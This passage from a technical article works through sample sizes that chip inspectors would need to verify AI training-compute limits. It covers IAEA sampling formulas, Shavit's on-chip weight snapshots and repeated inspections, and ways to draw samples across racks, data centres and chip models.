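The IAEA's formula is always within two checks of the exact answer, and the closer approximation in the IAEA's manual matches all eight exact answers. The binomial is close to exact in the top row, where the sample is a tiny part of the register. It is about 1% too high when inspectors sample 2% of the chips and 12% too high when they sample a fifth.

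In the bottom row, the binomial formula gives a sample of 230,258 chips from a register of 100,000 because it assumes that inspectors return each chip to the draw. They would then need 230,258 random draws for a 90% chance of picking the single violating chip, and would examine many compliant chips several times. If they don't put chips back, they need to check 90% of the register for the same chance.

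The error can matter at realistic scales. For the goal of 14 chips among a million, the binomial adds about 12,800 checks to the roughly 152,000 that inspectors need. Since a laptop can calculate the exact answer in a moment, inspectors have little reason to use the binomial once the sample exceeds a few percent of the register.

Raising the detection probability from 90% to 95% increases the sample by the usual 30% in the top row but by only 6% in the bottom row. Reaching 99% in the top row would take 458 checks, exactly twice the number for 90%. Each tenfold cut in the chance of a miss adds about the same number of checks, as long as the sample remains a small part of the register.

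All of these differences are minor compared with the effect of the goal number, *D*, which can change the sample size by a factor of several hundred. On a register of four million chips, a 90% chance of detection requires 893 checks if *D* is 10,300 chips, 6,573 if it is 1,400 and about 607,000 if it is 14.

### The same calculation for a list of buildings

The formula works for any complete list, not only lists of chips. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) applies it to places in the United States where someone might hide undeclared chips. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 households, so an owner who wants to disguise that load has to put the cluster behind the electricity meter of a much larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites use at least five times as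 much power as the cluster.

A training run of 10^26 operations spread over clusters of this size would need about 130 sites to finish within two years. With *N* at 235,000 and *D* at 130, the formula gives roughly 5,300 inspections for 95% detection, or fewer than 3,000 a year. Parshall considers this manageable because American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 sites, so the number of inspections rises to about 24,000 a year.

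This partly covers chips that were never on the register, which inspectors cannot find by sampling declared chips. But the list of buildings is also incomplete, because Parshall excludes clusters that generate their own power. For the headline figures, Parshall assumes that inspectors who enter the right building always find the hidden chips. If owners can also put small clusters inside very large industrial sites, the figure for the 10^26-operation run rises to about 6,700 inspections a year.

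### Why inspectors should not check a fixed percentage

A longer register hardly needs a larger sample if the same *share* of chips is in violation. These are the exact sample sizes for 90% detection when that share is 1%:

| Chips on the register | Violating chips | Checks needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 205 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 227 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 229 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 230 |
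| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 230 |

Each draw has about a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a violating chip, whatever the length of the register. The chance changes only because drawn chips are removed, and in a long register this effect is negligible. Drawing 229 compliant chips from a register of 100,000 raises the violating share of the remaining chips from 1% to 1.002%. In a register of 100 chips, each draw removes a noticeable part of the whole, so the chance changes enough to affect the calculation.

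Inspecting a fixed share of chips, such as 10%, can require far more checks than necessary. For the register of 100,000 chips, it would mean 10,000 checks, about 44 times as many as inspectors need to detect a violation involving 1,000 chips. For the register of four million, it would mean 400,000 checks, when 893 would be enough to detect a violation involving 10,300 chips.

The rule can also give too little protection. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10% sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one bad item when there are 50, but only a 10% chance when there is one. With ten violating chips, the chance is about 65%. At a site with 20 chips, a 10% sample is two chips, which gives inspectors a 19% chance of noticing that two are missing.

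On any long register, a 10% sample gives at least a 90% chance of detection if 22 or more chips are in violation. Anyone who always samples 10% has therefore chosen a goal number of 22, probably without knowing it. A fixed percentage is fine if it is calculated from the goal number. Under the IAEA's formula, the share of the register to sample for a goal number *D* is 1 − *β*^(1/*D*), regardless of the register's length. For 90% detection (*β* = 0.1), that share is about 15% for a goal of 14 chips and 0.02% for a goal of 10,300.

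### What a clean sample shows

If inspectors check 229 chips from the register of 100,000 and find nothing wrong, they can rule out 1,000 or more violating chips at 90% confidence. If there had been that many, inspectors would have found a violating chip in at least nine out of ten samples of this size.

The inspection could easily have missed a smaller violation. If an owner had 100 violating chips, the sample would be clean about 80% of the time, and if the owner had ten, it would be clean 98% of the time. Only checking every chip on the register can show that none are in violation.

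The same sample with no violations supports several statements, because a lower confidence level gives a tighter limit. If the 229 checks find no violations, inspectors can rule out about 300 or more violating chips at 50% confidence, 1,000 or more at 90%, and about 1,300 or more at 95%. A government could choose whichever pair makes the result sound more reassuring or alarming, so inspectors should set both the confidence level and the limit before they draw the sample, and report them together.

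If the sample is clean, any violating chips must be among those the inspectors did not check, so they make up a larger share of the unchecked chips than of the whole register. The difference is small on a long register but matters on a short one. Darby's 37 clean items leave 63 of 100 unchecked, so five defective items would be 5% of the total but 8% of the unchecked items.

None of these percentages is the probability that the owner is honest. To calculate that, inspectors also need a prior, their estimate of how likely each possibility was before the inspection.

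### How prior suspicion changes the conclusion

In this example, two governments receive the same clean sample of 229 chips. Both consider three possibilities: the owner has 0, 100, or 1,000 violating chips. One government mostly trusts the owner and the other does not.

To update its estimates, each government multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of a clean sample if that possibility were true. Those chances are 1 for no violating chips, 0.795 for 100 and 0.0998 for 1,000. For the suspicious government, the products are 0.2 × 1 = 0.200, 0.4 × 0.795 = 0.318 and 0.4 × 0.0998 = 0.040. It then divides each product by their total, 0.558, to get the new probabilities.

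| Violating chips | Trusting government, before | Trusting, after | Suspicious government, before | Suspicious, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 40% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 40% | 7% |

Both governments can now largely rule out a violation of 1,000 chips, which the sample was designed to catch. They still disagree strongly about whether the owner is honest. The suspicious government has more reason than before to believe that 100 chips are in violation, because the inspection nearly ruled out the main alternative, 1,000 chips, but did not rule out 100.

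Checking more chips would narrow the gap. If the inspectors had drawn 2,276 chips, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 100 violating chips, a clean result would have raised the suspicious government's estimate of the probability that the owner was honest from 20% to 83%. A government worried about small violations therefore has to ask for a sample large enough to detect them, because a clean result from a smaller sample would be less reassuring.

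Some inspection systems base sample size partly on prior trust. The IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a violation in states with more credibility and in less sensitive facilities, according to Lee and colleagues. In financial and quality auditing, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 2022) lets auditors set a level of trust from earlier results, then minimizes the expected sample size for that level.

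This is harder to arrange between rivals. A country would object to a treaty that rated it as less trustworthy than its neighbour, and the two sides would never agree on the ratings. It is probably easier to use the same *D* and *β* for every country and let each government combine the inspection result with its own intelligence. Governments could still negotiate a right to request larger samples, which a suspicious government would use more often.

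## Catching a training run through repeated inspections over a year

A large training run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors don't have to catch it in a single visit. If they check a few chips every month, each visit may have only a small chance of exposing the run, but the overall chance grows with each visit. Shavit calculated in 2023 how many chips inspectors would have to check this way to find a single chip that holds evidence of a forbidden run.

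### How a chip comes to hold evidence

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Each chip in a large run holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every step. Shavit's firmware copies that piece at random moments for its log, and he calls each copy a weight snapshot. The firmware briefly freezes the chip, sends the copy to the owner's storage and saves the copy's fingerprint on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the fingerprint and send it to a server the inspectors trust, which must confirm receipt before the chip resumes work. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

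Let *f* be the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and suppose the owner uses a chip in the run for *t* days. Divide that time into a large number *m* of short intervals. The chance of a snapshot in any one interval is *ft*/*m*, so the chance of none at all is (1 − *ft*/*m*)^*m*, which approaches e^(−*ft*) as the intervals shrink. The chip therefore holds at least one snapshot with probability

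1 − e^(−*ft*).

Shavit sets *f* at 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip then has a 63% chance of holding a snapshot after ten days in the run and a 95% chance after 30.

Snapshots can slow a training run, since the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen. At Shavit's rate, a run on 100,000 chips would produce a snapshot about every nine seconds. He wants the rate to be as low as possible while still leaving evidence on most of the chips involved. At a tenth of his rate, a chip would have only a 26% chance of holding a snapshot after 30 days, and his formula would require almost four times as many checks.

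No agreement can yet rely on weight snapshots logged on the chip as evidence. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart rated this logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They expected a method for testing the owner's account of each snapshot to take one to three years to develop.

### Deriving Shavit's formula

The formula has eight symbols, some of which stand for quantities that already have another name:

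- *H* is the number of operations the run performs after it passes the legal limit.
- *a* is the number of operations one chip performs in a day.
- *T* is the number of days the run takes to perform *H*.
- *T*_m is the number of days between inspections.
- *C* is the number of chips on the register, called *N* in the single-visit formulas.
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
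- *p* is the required chance of catching the run, the same as 1 − *β*.
- *s* is the number of chips that inspectors check at each inspection.

For example, an owner with 100,000 H100s might perform 9.9 × 10^24 forbidden operations over a year. Shavit assumes that every chip runs at its full 16-bit speed, about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs *H*/(*aT*) chips, or 314. The probability that a randomly chosen chip is one of them is *H*/(*aTC*), or 0.314%.

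The chip must also hold a snapshot. Shavit uses the chance that it does so after one full interval between inspections, 1 − e^(−*fT*_m), which is 95% for 30 days. Call the chance that one check finds evidence *r*:

*r* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*_m)).

In the example, *r* is 0.298%. This is slightly pessimistic, because chips collect more snapshots as the run goes on. For a year-long run, the pessimism raises the required sample by about 5%.

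An inspection of *s* chips finds nothing with probability (1 − *r*)^*s*. This is the binomial shortcut, which is accurate enough here because inspectors check a tiny part of the register. There are *T*/*T*_m inspections during the run, and all of them find nothing with probability (1 − *r*)^(*sT*/*T*_m). Inspectors need this to be no more than 1 − *p*:

(1 − *r*)^(*sT*/*T*_m) ≤ 1 − *p*.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by log(1 − *r*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives Shavit's Equation 1:

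*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *r*) × *T*_m/*T*.

For a 90% chance of catching the run in the example, inspectors have to check 64 chips every 30 days. Each inspection has only about a 17% chance of finding evidence.

The derivation in Shavit's Appendix B contains two slips. He writes the chance of catching the run over several inspections as (1 − *p*_n)^*k*, where *p*_n is the chance that one inspection misses it and *k* is the number of inspections. That is the chance that *every* inspection finds evidence, which in the example is less than one in a billion. The correct expression is 1 − *p*_n^*k*, one minus the chance that they all miss. The appendix also ends with *s* ≤ where it should have *s* ≥, which would allow inspectors to check no chips at all. Equation 1 in the main text has the correct sign, and neither slip affects his results.

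If the owner disables the logging to avoid leaving snapshots, the inspectors look for disabled firmware or signs of tampering instead. The same formula applies without the snapshot term, provided the inspectors recognise every chip with disabled logging.

The 90% figure is the chance of catching the run by about the time it ends. At a steady rate of inspection, the chance is 44% a quarter of the way through and 68% halfway through. By the end, the owner has a finished model, and Shavit warns that its weights can be copied without anyone noticing. Inspectors who want to stop the run earlier can use a smaller *H* in the formula, but halving *H* roughly doubles the number of checks.

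### Shavit's table, and the same calculation for 2026

Shavit calculated the yearly number of checks for runs of different sizes. These are five of his six rows, for a 90% chance of detection:

| Model | Operations (*H*) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
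| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

GPT-3 and PaLM were real models from OpenAI and Google. The Chinchilla rows are projections of what larger models would need. A dash means the owner has too few chips to complete the run in a year.

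The caption gives *T* as 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only if the run lasts 365 days and inspectors visit every 30 days. With a 30-day run, the 771 would be 758, and the 7 in the same row would be impossible because the run would need about 3,820 chips and the owner has only 1,000.

The two figures for 100,000 chips are close because the length of the run almost cancels out of the yearly total. If the run uses a small part of the register, the number of checks a year is about 2.4 times the number of such runs that all the registered chips could complete in a year. For example, 100,000 H100s could complete about 318 runs of 9.9 × 10^24 operations a year, so catching one would take roughly 770 checks a year.

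According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra. That is about eight times Shavit's projection for Chinchilla-1T and twice the figure for Grok 4. When a developer does not publish the number, Epoch AI can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the GPT-6 Astra run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which includes the GB200. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 GB200s would take about 103 days to perform 10^27 operations, so Epoch AI's estimate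 is consistent with the reported number of GPUs.

Smaller training runs have become routine. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 runs of that size a month by the end of 2027.

This table repeats Shavit's calculation for the GB200, again at full 16-bit speed, with a one-year run and inspections every 30 days:

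| Operations (*H*) | GB200s needed for a one-year run | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 1 million chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 | 141 | 1,719 | 17,194 | 171,942 |
| 10^26 | 1,410 | 171 | 1,719 | 17,194 |
| 10^27 | 14,094 | 17 | 171 | 1,719 |

Inspectors would have to check only 171 chips a year, about 14 a month, from a register of one million GB200s to catch an owner who performs 10^27 operations beyond the limit. If the limit is 5 × 10^26 operations and the whole run is 10^27, only snapshots from the second half are evidence of a violation, so the number of chips rises to 343. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed would double that number again.

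Even then, the sample is small, and for a single data centre it can be tiny. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. About one check a week there would give a 90% chance of catching 10^27 forbidden operations. The same chance of catching 10^25 would take about 5,350 checks a year, or 15 a day.

Shavit expected the number of checks needed to catch the training of a model of a given capability to rise as chips and training methods improve. But he thought the runs of greatest concern might be those near the frontier, which would remain easy to catch. That is less reassuring if smaller runs can also produce dangerous models. On a register of a million chips, catching runs of 10^26 operations would require ten times as many checks as catching runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

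### Can the owner escape by changing the number of chips?

An owner might try to evade inspectors by using fewer chips for longer. With 1/*k* as many chips, the run takes *k* times as long. Each check is then 1/*k* as likely to find a chip from the run, but inspectors make *k* times as many checks before it ends, so the expected number of finds stays the same.

Shavit tested how closely the two effects cancel out. He assumed that every chip in the run holds a snapshot and that the inspectors have set their sample for a 90% chance of catching the original, shorter run. Stretching the run *k* times changes the chance of detection to

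1 − (1 − *b*/*k*)^(*ks*),

where *b* is the share of the registered chips that the original run would have used and *s* is the number of checks during that run. He tried values of *k* up to 100 and of *b* up to 20%, and found that detection never fell by as much as 5%. In the worst of these cases it falls from 90% to about 87%. For a run that would have used 1% of the chips, the drop is about a tenth of a percentage point.

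Repeated inspections remove most of the advantage an owner gains against a single visit by training on fewer chips for longer. On a register of four million chips, inspectors making one visit need 893 checks to catch a 100-day run on 10,300 chips, but 6,573 to catch a 740-day run on 1,400. If they spread those checks over the run and visit every 30 days, they need about 268 per visit for the short run and 266 for the long one. A monthly programme designed for the short run would catch the long one about as reliably, although possibly much later.

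The owner could instead use more chips for less time, so that many of them never take a snapshot. Shavit proved that this cannot lower the chance of detection. The total chip time stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots. Spreading the snapshots over more chips leaves fewer chips with two or more, so the number with at least one goes up.

The run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, for example, takes about 114,600 days of H100 time, however the owner divides the work, and produces about 11,460 snapshots. The table assumes a register of 100,000 chips and 60 checks after the run has ended.

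| H100s used | Days each | Chips with at least one snapshot | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,819 | 30 | 3,629 | 89% |
| 11,458 | 10 | 7,243 | 99% |
| 38,194 | 3 | 9,899 | 99.8% |

Shavit's proof mistakenly evaluates a function at 0 instead of 1 and leaves a logarithm out of the derivative. The conclusion still holds because (1 − e^(−*ft*))/*t* decreases as *t* grows. In other words, each additional day on the same chip adds less to the chance that the chip holds a snapshot.

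### What the results assume

Both results depend on the snapshots' fingerprints staying on the chips. The run in the last row of the table takes three days and could easily fall between two visits, in which case inspectors would catch it only because the fingerprints were still there. If the owner could erase them, a quick run on many chips would be the best way to cheat.

The owner could also scrap the chips used in the run and report them as broken. In the example with 100,000 H100s, the year-long run uses only 314 chips, or about 0.3% of the stock. Shavit would have inspectors investigate if an owner loses a large number of chips, but this loss may not seem large enough. A safer rule would keep every scrapped chip on the register until inspectors have had a chance to select it and read its log.

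The formula also treats the draws at different inspections as independent, so every chip has to go back into the draw after each visit. A chip with a clean log in January could still be used for the training run in February. If inspectors saved work by leaving out chips they had already checked that year, the owner would know exactly which chips were safe to use for the rest of it.

Finally, every chip that could contribute to the run has to be on the register and subject to logging. Shavit doubted that this would be possible from the start, because scientists use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no simple way for firmware to tell that work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, so his guarantee covers only those that the owner allows inspectors to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* likewise says that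 the effectiveness of monitoring depends on the share of all chips it covers. On a register of 100,000 H100s, exempting even 0.5% would leave 500 chips unmonitored, more than enough for the run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations.

### When several owners share a run

If one of ten companies with 100,000 H100s each performs 9.9 × 10^24 forbidden operations on its own chips over a year, 771 checks at that company give a 90% chance of catching it. If all ten share the work, each contributes only 31 or 32 chips, and the same 771 checks at any one company have about a 21% chance of finding evidence. A government that audits only the company it suspects would probably find nothing.

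If inspectors make the 771 checks at every company, their chance of finding evidence somewhere is again about 90%. Clean results from all ten companies together are good evidence, though any one alone means little. The approach fails if inspectors leave some owners out, and calculating each owner's sample separately gives them a reason to. An owner with 300 H100s cannot complete this run alone in a year, so the formula gives a sample size of zero there, even though a hundred such owners have 30,000 chips between them.

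The five largest owners of AI computing power, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by then. Inspectors who visited only these five companies would miss the equivalent of almost six million H100s, enough for about 185 training runs of 10^27 operations each per year.

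Several chip owners can also host parts of the same training run without knowing it. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a developer can rent from several of them. A sample drawn separately for each owner could therefore miss a run that one developer had split among three clouds.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) states the general requirement that inspectors monitor every combination of chips that together exceeds the threshold. Shavit meets this requirement by treating all owners as one, with *C* as the total number of chips. Every chip is then equally likely to be selected, whoever owns it, and one find anywhere counts as detection. If all 20.2 million chips were H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run anywhere would take about 1,540 checks a year for a run of 10^27 operations, 15,400 for 10^26 and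 154,000 for 10^25. Shavit thought an inspectorate about as large as the IAEA's could handle inspections for runs of 10^25 operations or more.

One government can audit its own companies, but sampling the whole world's chips requires an international body that every owner's government accepts. A less ambitious agreement could treat each country as a single owner. Inspectors would then catch a government that orders its companies to pool their chips, which is the case that worries Shavit most, but not two governments that pool chips with each other. They would also miss a developer who rents chips in several countries, unless they combined results across countries.

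### Alterations that last and alterations that owners can undo

Repeated visits help most when a violation leaves permanent evidence. Suppose an owner alters 314 of 100,000 chips so that they stop logging, uses them for forbidden work for a month, and never does so again. Inspectors check 64 chips every 30 days and would recognise any alteration they saw. If the owner had to cut open each chip's package to alter it, the damage is still there a year later, and every visit is another chance to find it. The inspectors have an 18% chance of finding an altered chip after one visit and a 91% chance after twelve.

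Now suppose that the owner only changed the firmware and can restore it without a trace. If one inspection falls within that month, the chance of detection is 18%, and later visits don't increase it. If the owner restores the firmware before the inspectors arrive, the chance is zero, even if they check ten times as many chips, because none would be in violation by then.

Ansari considers the lack of continuous monitoring one of the main limitations of physical inspection. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would continuously monitor chip use at declared sites, probably with a combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and people on site. Where that is not enough to rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off.

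Inspectors who visit only occasionally can instead give owners less time to undo a change. Among other measures for exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose asking the owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. Another option is to make changes leave a permanent record. If each chip logged every firmware version it had run, in memory that the owner could not rewrite, then a year later inspectors could find an hour with the wrong firmware as easily as a hole in the chip's package.

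## Drawing the sample across racks, data centres and dates

The formulas assume that inspectors are equally likely to pick any chip on the register and that the owner can neither influence the selection nor fix the selected chips before they are inspected. An owner who can do either can pass an inspection with thousands of chips in violation. The owner also decides where the violating chips are, which could be in a few racks, in one building or scattered across a country. Some sampling methods work well against one arrangement and badly against another.

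### Freeze the register, draw, then inspect at once

First, the owner freezes the register by putting the entries in a fixed order, numbering them from 1 to *N* and giving inspectors a signed copy. An owner who could still edit the list after the draw could swap good chips into the selected positions or mark a chip they didn't want inspected as scrapped. If the owner considers the full list too sensitive to share, they can combine each entry with random digits, so that nobody can guess its contents, and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. They then reveal only the entries that the draw selects.

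The two sides then draw the numbers. The IAEA's 1982 manual covers random number tables, pocket calculators and computers. Any of these is fine if both sides trust the person operating it, but rivals probably won't. Given a free choice, inspectors might pick the machines they most want to spy on, and an owner would pick chips that would pass inspection.

A commit-and-reveal procedure lets both sides take part in the draw without either controlling it:

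1. The owner and the inspectors each choose a secret random number of, say, 40 digits.
2. Each side sends the other a fingerprint of its number. This commits both sides, because neither can later find a different number with the same fingerprint.
3. The owner reveals their number, and then the inspectors reveal theirs. Each side checks the other's number against the fingerprint.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last 40 digits of the sum.
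5. They feed the result into a program that both sides agreed on beforehand, which turns it into *n* different positions on the register. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same positions.

On the register of 20 chips, suppose the owner chooses 16 and the inspectors choose 13. The sum is 29, and subtracting 20 gives chip 9. If either side chooses its number at random, all 20 chips are equally likely to be selected, whatever the other side chooses. The numbers used in practice have to be long, because a side that received the fingerprint of a number between 1 and 20 could fingerprint all 20 possibilities and see which one matched.

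The owner should reveal their number first, because whoever reveals second knows the sample before the other side does. If the owner were second, they could find a violating chip in the sample, blame a computer fault and ask for a new draw. One such excuse would cut a 90% chance of detection to 81%, because both samples would have to include a violating chip, and two excuses would cut it to 73%. Inspectors going second could still abandon a draw that missed the machines they were curious about, so an agreement could make them forfeit the visit if they fail to reveal their number.

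Inspectors need access to the chips as soon as they draw the sample. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are in violation and inspectors draw 229, which will include 2.3 violating chips on average. An owner who saw the sample in advance would have to fix only two or three chips and could do that overnight, whereas one who knew only that inspectors were coming would have to fix all 1,000 to be safe. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive, while the doors are being watched.

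A sample of 229 chips may take days to examine, so even a draw on site gives the owner time to work on the chips at the end of the list. Inspectors can avoid this by drawing a new batch every hour or so, leaving out chips they have already checked on that visit. The owner then learns which chips are in each batch only shortly before inspectors examine them. The detection probability is the same as for one large draw.

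### Violating chips that share a rack

Opening a rack takes some effort, so inspectors may want to check several chips in each rack they open. Whether they should depends on how the owner has arranged the violating chips.

An owner might have 1,400 racks of 72 chips, or 100,800 chips, of which 1,008 are in violation. If inspectors draw individual chips at random from the whole register, checking 229 gives them a 90% chance of finding at least one violating chip, however the owner has arranged the violating chips. But those 229 chips will be spread across about 211 racks.

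Suppose the violating chips completely fill 14 of 1,400 racks, each holding 72 chips. Checking one chip is then enough to tell whether a rack is bad. Inspectors need to sample 212 racks for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 14. Checking all 72 chips in each sampled rack would take 15,264 checks instead of 212, with the same probability of detection.

Now suppose the owner has put one violating chip in each of 1,008 racks. If the inspectors check every chip in two randomly chosen racks, they find nothing only if both racks are among the 392 clean ones. The chance of that is

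392/1,400 × 391/1,399 ≈ 0.08,

so 144 checks in only two racks give a detection probability of 92%. This looks like a bargain. But if the owner expects it and fills 14 racks instead, the same two racks give a detection probability of 2%.

The table compares three ways of checking this owner's chips, including a case in between where 84 racks hold 12 violating chips each.

| What inspectors check | Chips checked | 14 racks with 72 violating chips | 84 racks with 12 | 1,008 racks with one |
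|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One chip in each of 230 racks | 230 | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Four chips in each of 58 racks | 232 | 45% | 85% | 91% |
| Every chip in two racks | 144 | 2% | 12% | 92% |

Only the first method reaches 90% against all three arrangements. Checking four chips per rack requires opening a quarter as many racks for about the same number of checks, but it does well only if the owner doesn't concentrate the violation.

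Inspectors should therefore draw chips, not racks, unless they also set the goal number in racks. If they draw whole racks, they have to assume that the owner has packed the violating chips into as few racks as possible. The goal number is then 14 racks out of 1,400, and the sample is 212 racks. Checking every chip in those racks is worthwhile only if checking the other 71 chips in each rack takes almost no extra effort, for example because inspectors can read all the serial numbers in a rack at a glance.

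Tight packing is also more natural for many violations. The 72 chips in a GB200 rack have fast connections to each other, so an owner who wants to train a forbidden model has good reason to use or divert whole racks. However, 14 missing racks would leave gaps on the floor that inspectors could notice by counting, so the owner would need to fill them.

### Violating chips at one data centre

The same problem is more serious with buildings, because inspectors can't open another building as easily as another rack. Suppose an owner has 50 data centres with 20,000 chips each, and all 10,000 violating chips are at one of them. If inspectors visit ten sites chosen at random, their chance of detecting the violation is at most 20%, even if they check all 200,000 chips at those sites. For a 90% chance, they have to visit 45 sites.

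The limit rises if the owner spreads the violation across more sites. With ten visits, the detection probability can't exceed 36% if the violation occupies two sites, 69% if it occupies five and 92% if it occupies ten. An owner who knows that inspectors visit only a few sites will therefore keep the violation at one site if they can.

Visiting all 50 sites and checking five chips at each works much better. Half the chips at the site in violation are illicit, so five checks there expose the owner about 97% of the time. If the owner has instead spread the 10,000 chips evenly over all the sites, the 250 checks still have a 92% chance of detecting a violation. A simple draw from the whole register needs 230 checks, only slightly fewer, and would send inspectors to nearly every site anyway. Checking the chips is a small part of the work, and travel is the main expense.

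If inspectors can visit only ten sites a month, they can build up coverage over time. Drawing ten sites at random from the full list each month gives a 91% chance of reaching the site with the violation within 11 months. Working through the list in rotation would reach every site within five months, but the owner would know that a site visited in January won't be inspected again until June. Inspectors could add a few random repeat visits each month to guard against violations that the owner can undo or move.

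### Dividing the checks between unequal chips

Chips on a real register differ in how useful they are to a cheater. An owner can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days with 23,382 H100s, 10,289 GB200s, or some mixture of the two, so inspectors need a sample that works for every mixture.

The IAEA has the same difficulty with containers that hold different amounts of uranium. Its solution is to sort similar items into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. Let *M* be the goal amount, *x*_k the amount that one item in stratum *k* contributes towards it, and *N*_k the number of items in that stratum. A cheater who takes everything from one stratum needs *M*/*x*_k items. Putting this number into the IAEA's formula as the goal number gives a sample of

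*n*_k = *N*_k(1 − *β*^(*x*_k/*M*)).

The manual shows that this also protects against a cheater who takes a smaller amount from each of several strata instead of staying within one. The chance of detection in each stratum is then below target, but the combined chance across the strata exactly meets it.

Suppose the cheater takes an amount *M*_k from stratum *k*, which involves *M*_k/*x*_k items. The inspectors have sampled a share 1 − *β*^(*x*_k/*M*) of the stratum, so each of those items escapes with a chance of *β*^(*x*_k/*M*). The chance that all of them escape is

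(*β*^(*x*_k/*M*))^(*M*_k/*x*_k) = *β*^(*M*_k/*M*).

The item size, *x*_k, has dropped out. The chance that the cheater escapes in every stratum is the product of these terms, and their exponents add up to 1 because the amounts *M*_k add up to *M*. The product is therefore *β*, the chance of a miss that the inspectors planned for, however the cheater divides the violation among the strata.

The manual's example is a uranium fuel plant with seven strata, where inspectors aim to detect the loss of 1,500 kg and accept a 5% chance of missing it. Suppose a cheater takes 400 kg from the first stratum, 1,000 kg from the second and 100 kg from the sixth. The chances of missing the loss in each stratum are 45%, 14% and 81%, each above the 5% limit, but the chance of missing all three is 4.9%.

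For an example with chips, take a register of 600,000 H100s and 400,000 GB200s, the run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and a 90% detection probability. The H100 counts as one unit and the GB200 as 2.27, so *M* is 23,382 units. The formula gives

- H100s: 600,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/23,382)) = 59.1, rounded up to 60 checks
- GB200s: 400,000 × (1 − 0.1^(2.27/23,382)) = 89.5, rounded up to 90 checks.

The owner can now use any mixture of the two models without improving the odds by much:

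| Chips used in the run | Chance of a miss among H100s | Chance of a miss among GB200s | Chance of missing both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 23,382 H100s | 9.2% | – | 9.2% |
| 10,289 GB200s | – | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 11,691 H100s and 5,145 GB200s | 31% | 31% | 9.6% |

All three chances are slightly below 10% because the IAEA's formula errs on the safe side and the inspectors rounded up.

Suppose the inspectors had instead treated the whole register as a million average chips. The average chip is worth 1.51 H100s, which gives a goal number of about 15,500 and a sample of 149. That is almost the same number of checks, but more of them would fall on H100s than on GB200s. An owner who used only GB200s would face a detection probability of 79% instead of 90%. To restore 90% with a single draw from the mixed register, the inspectors would need to check 224 chips, about 50% more than with two separate draws.

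Nuclear inspectors can't fully avoid this error, because even similar containers vary in weight. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that the IAEA's assumption of equal weights within a stratum is generally wrong to some extent, and derives adjusted sample sizes. The agency's plans still relied on that assumption when *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examined how random variation between items changes the expected sample size and the chance of selecting a falsified item. Chips are easier because two of the same model have the same rated speed, so sorting them by model removes most of the problem.

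### Why thin coverage attracts cheating

Inspectors can treat the inspection as a game between two players instead of starting from a formula. The cheater uses whichever items make detection least likely. The inspectors expect this and divide their checks to make detection as likely as possible even against the cheater's best choice. Game theorists call this a minimax solution.

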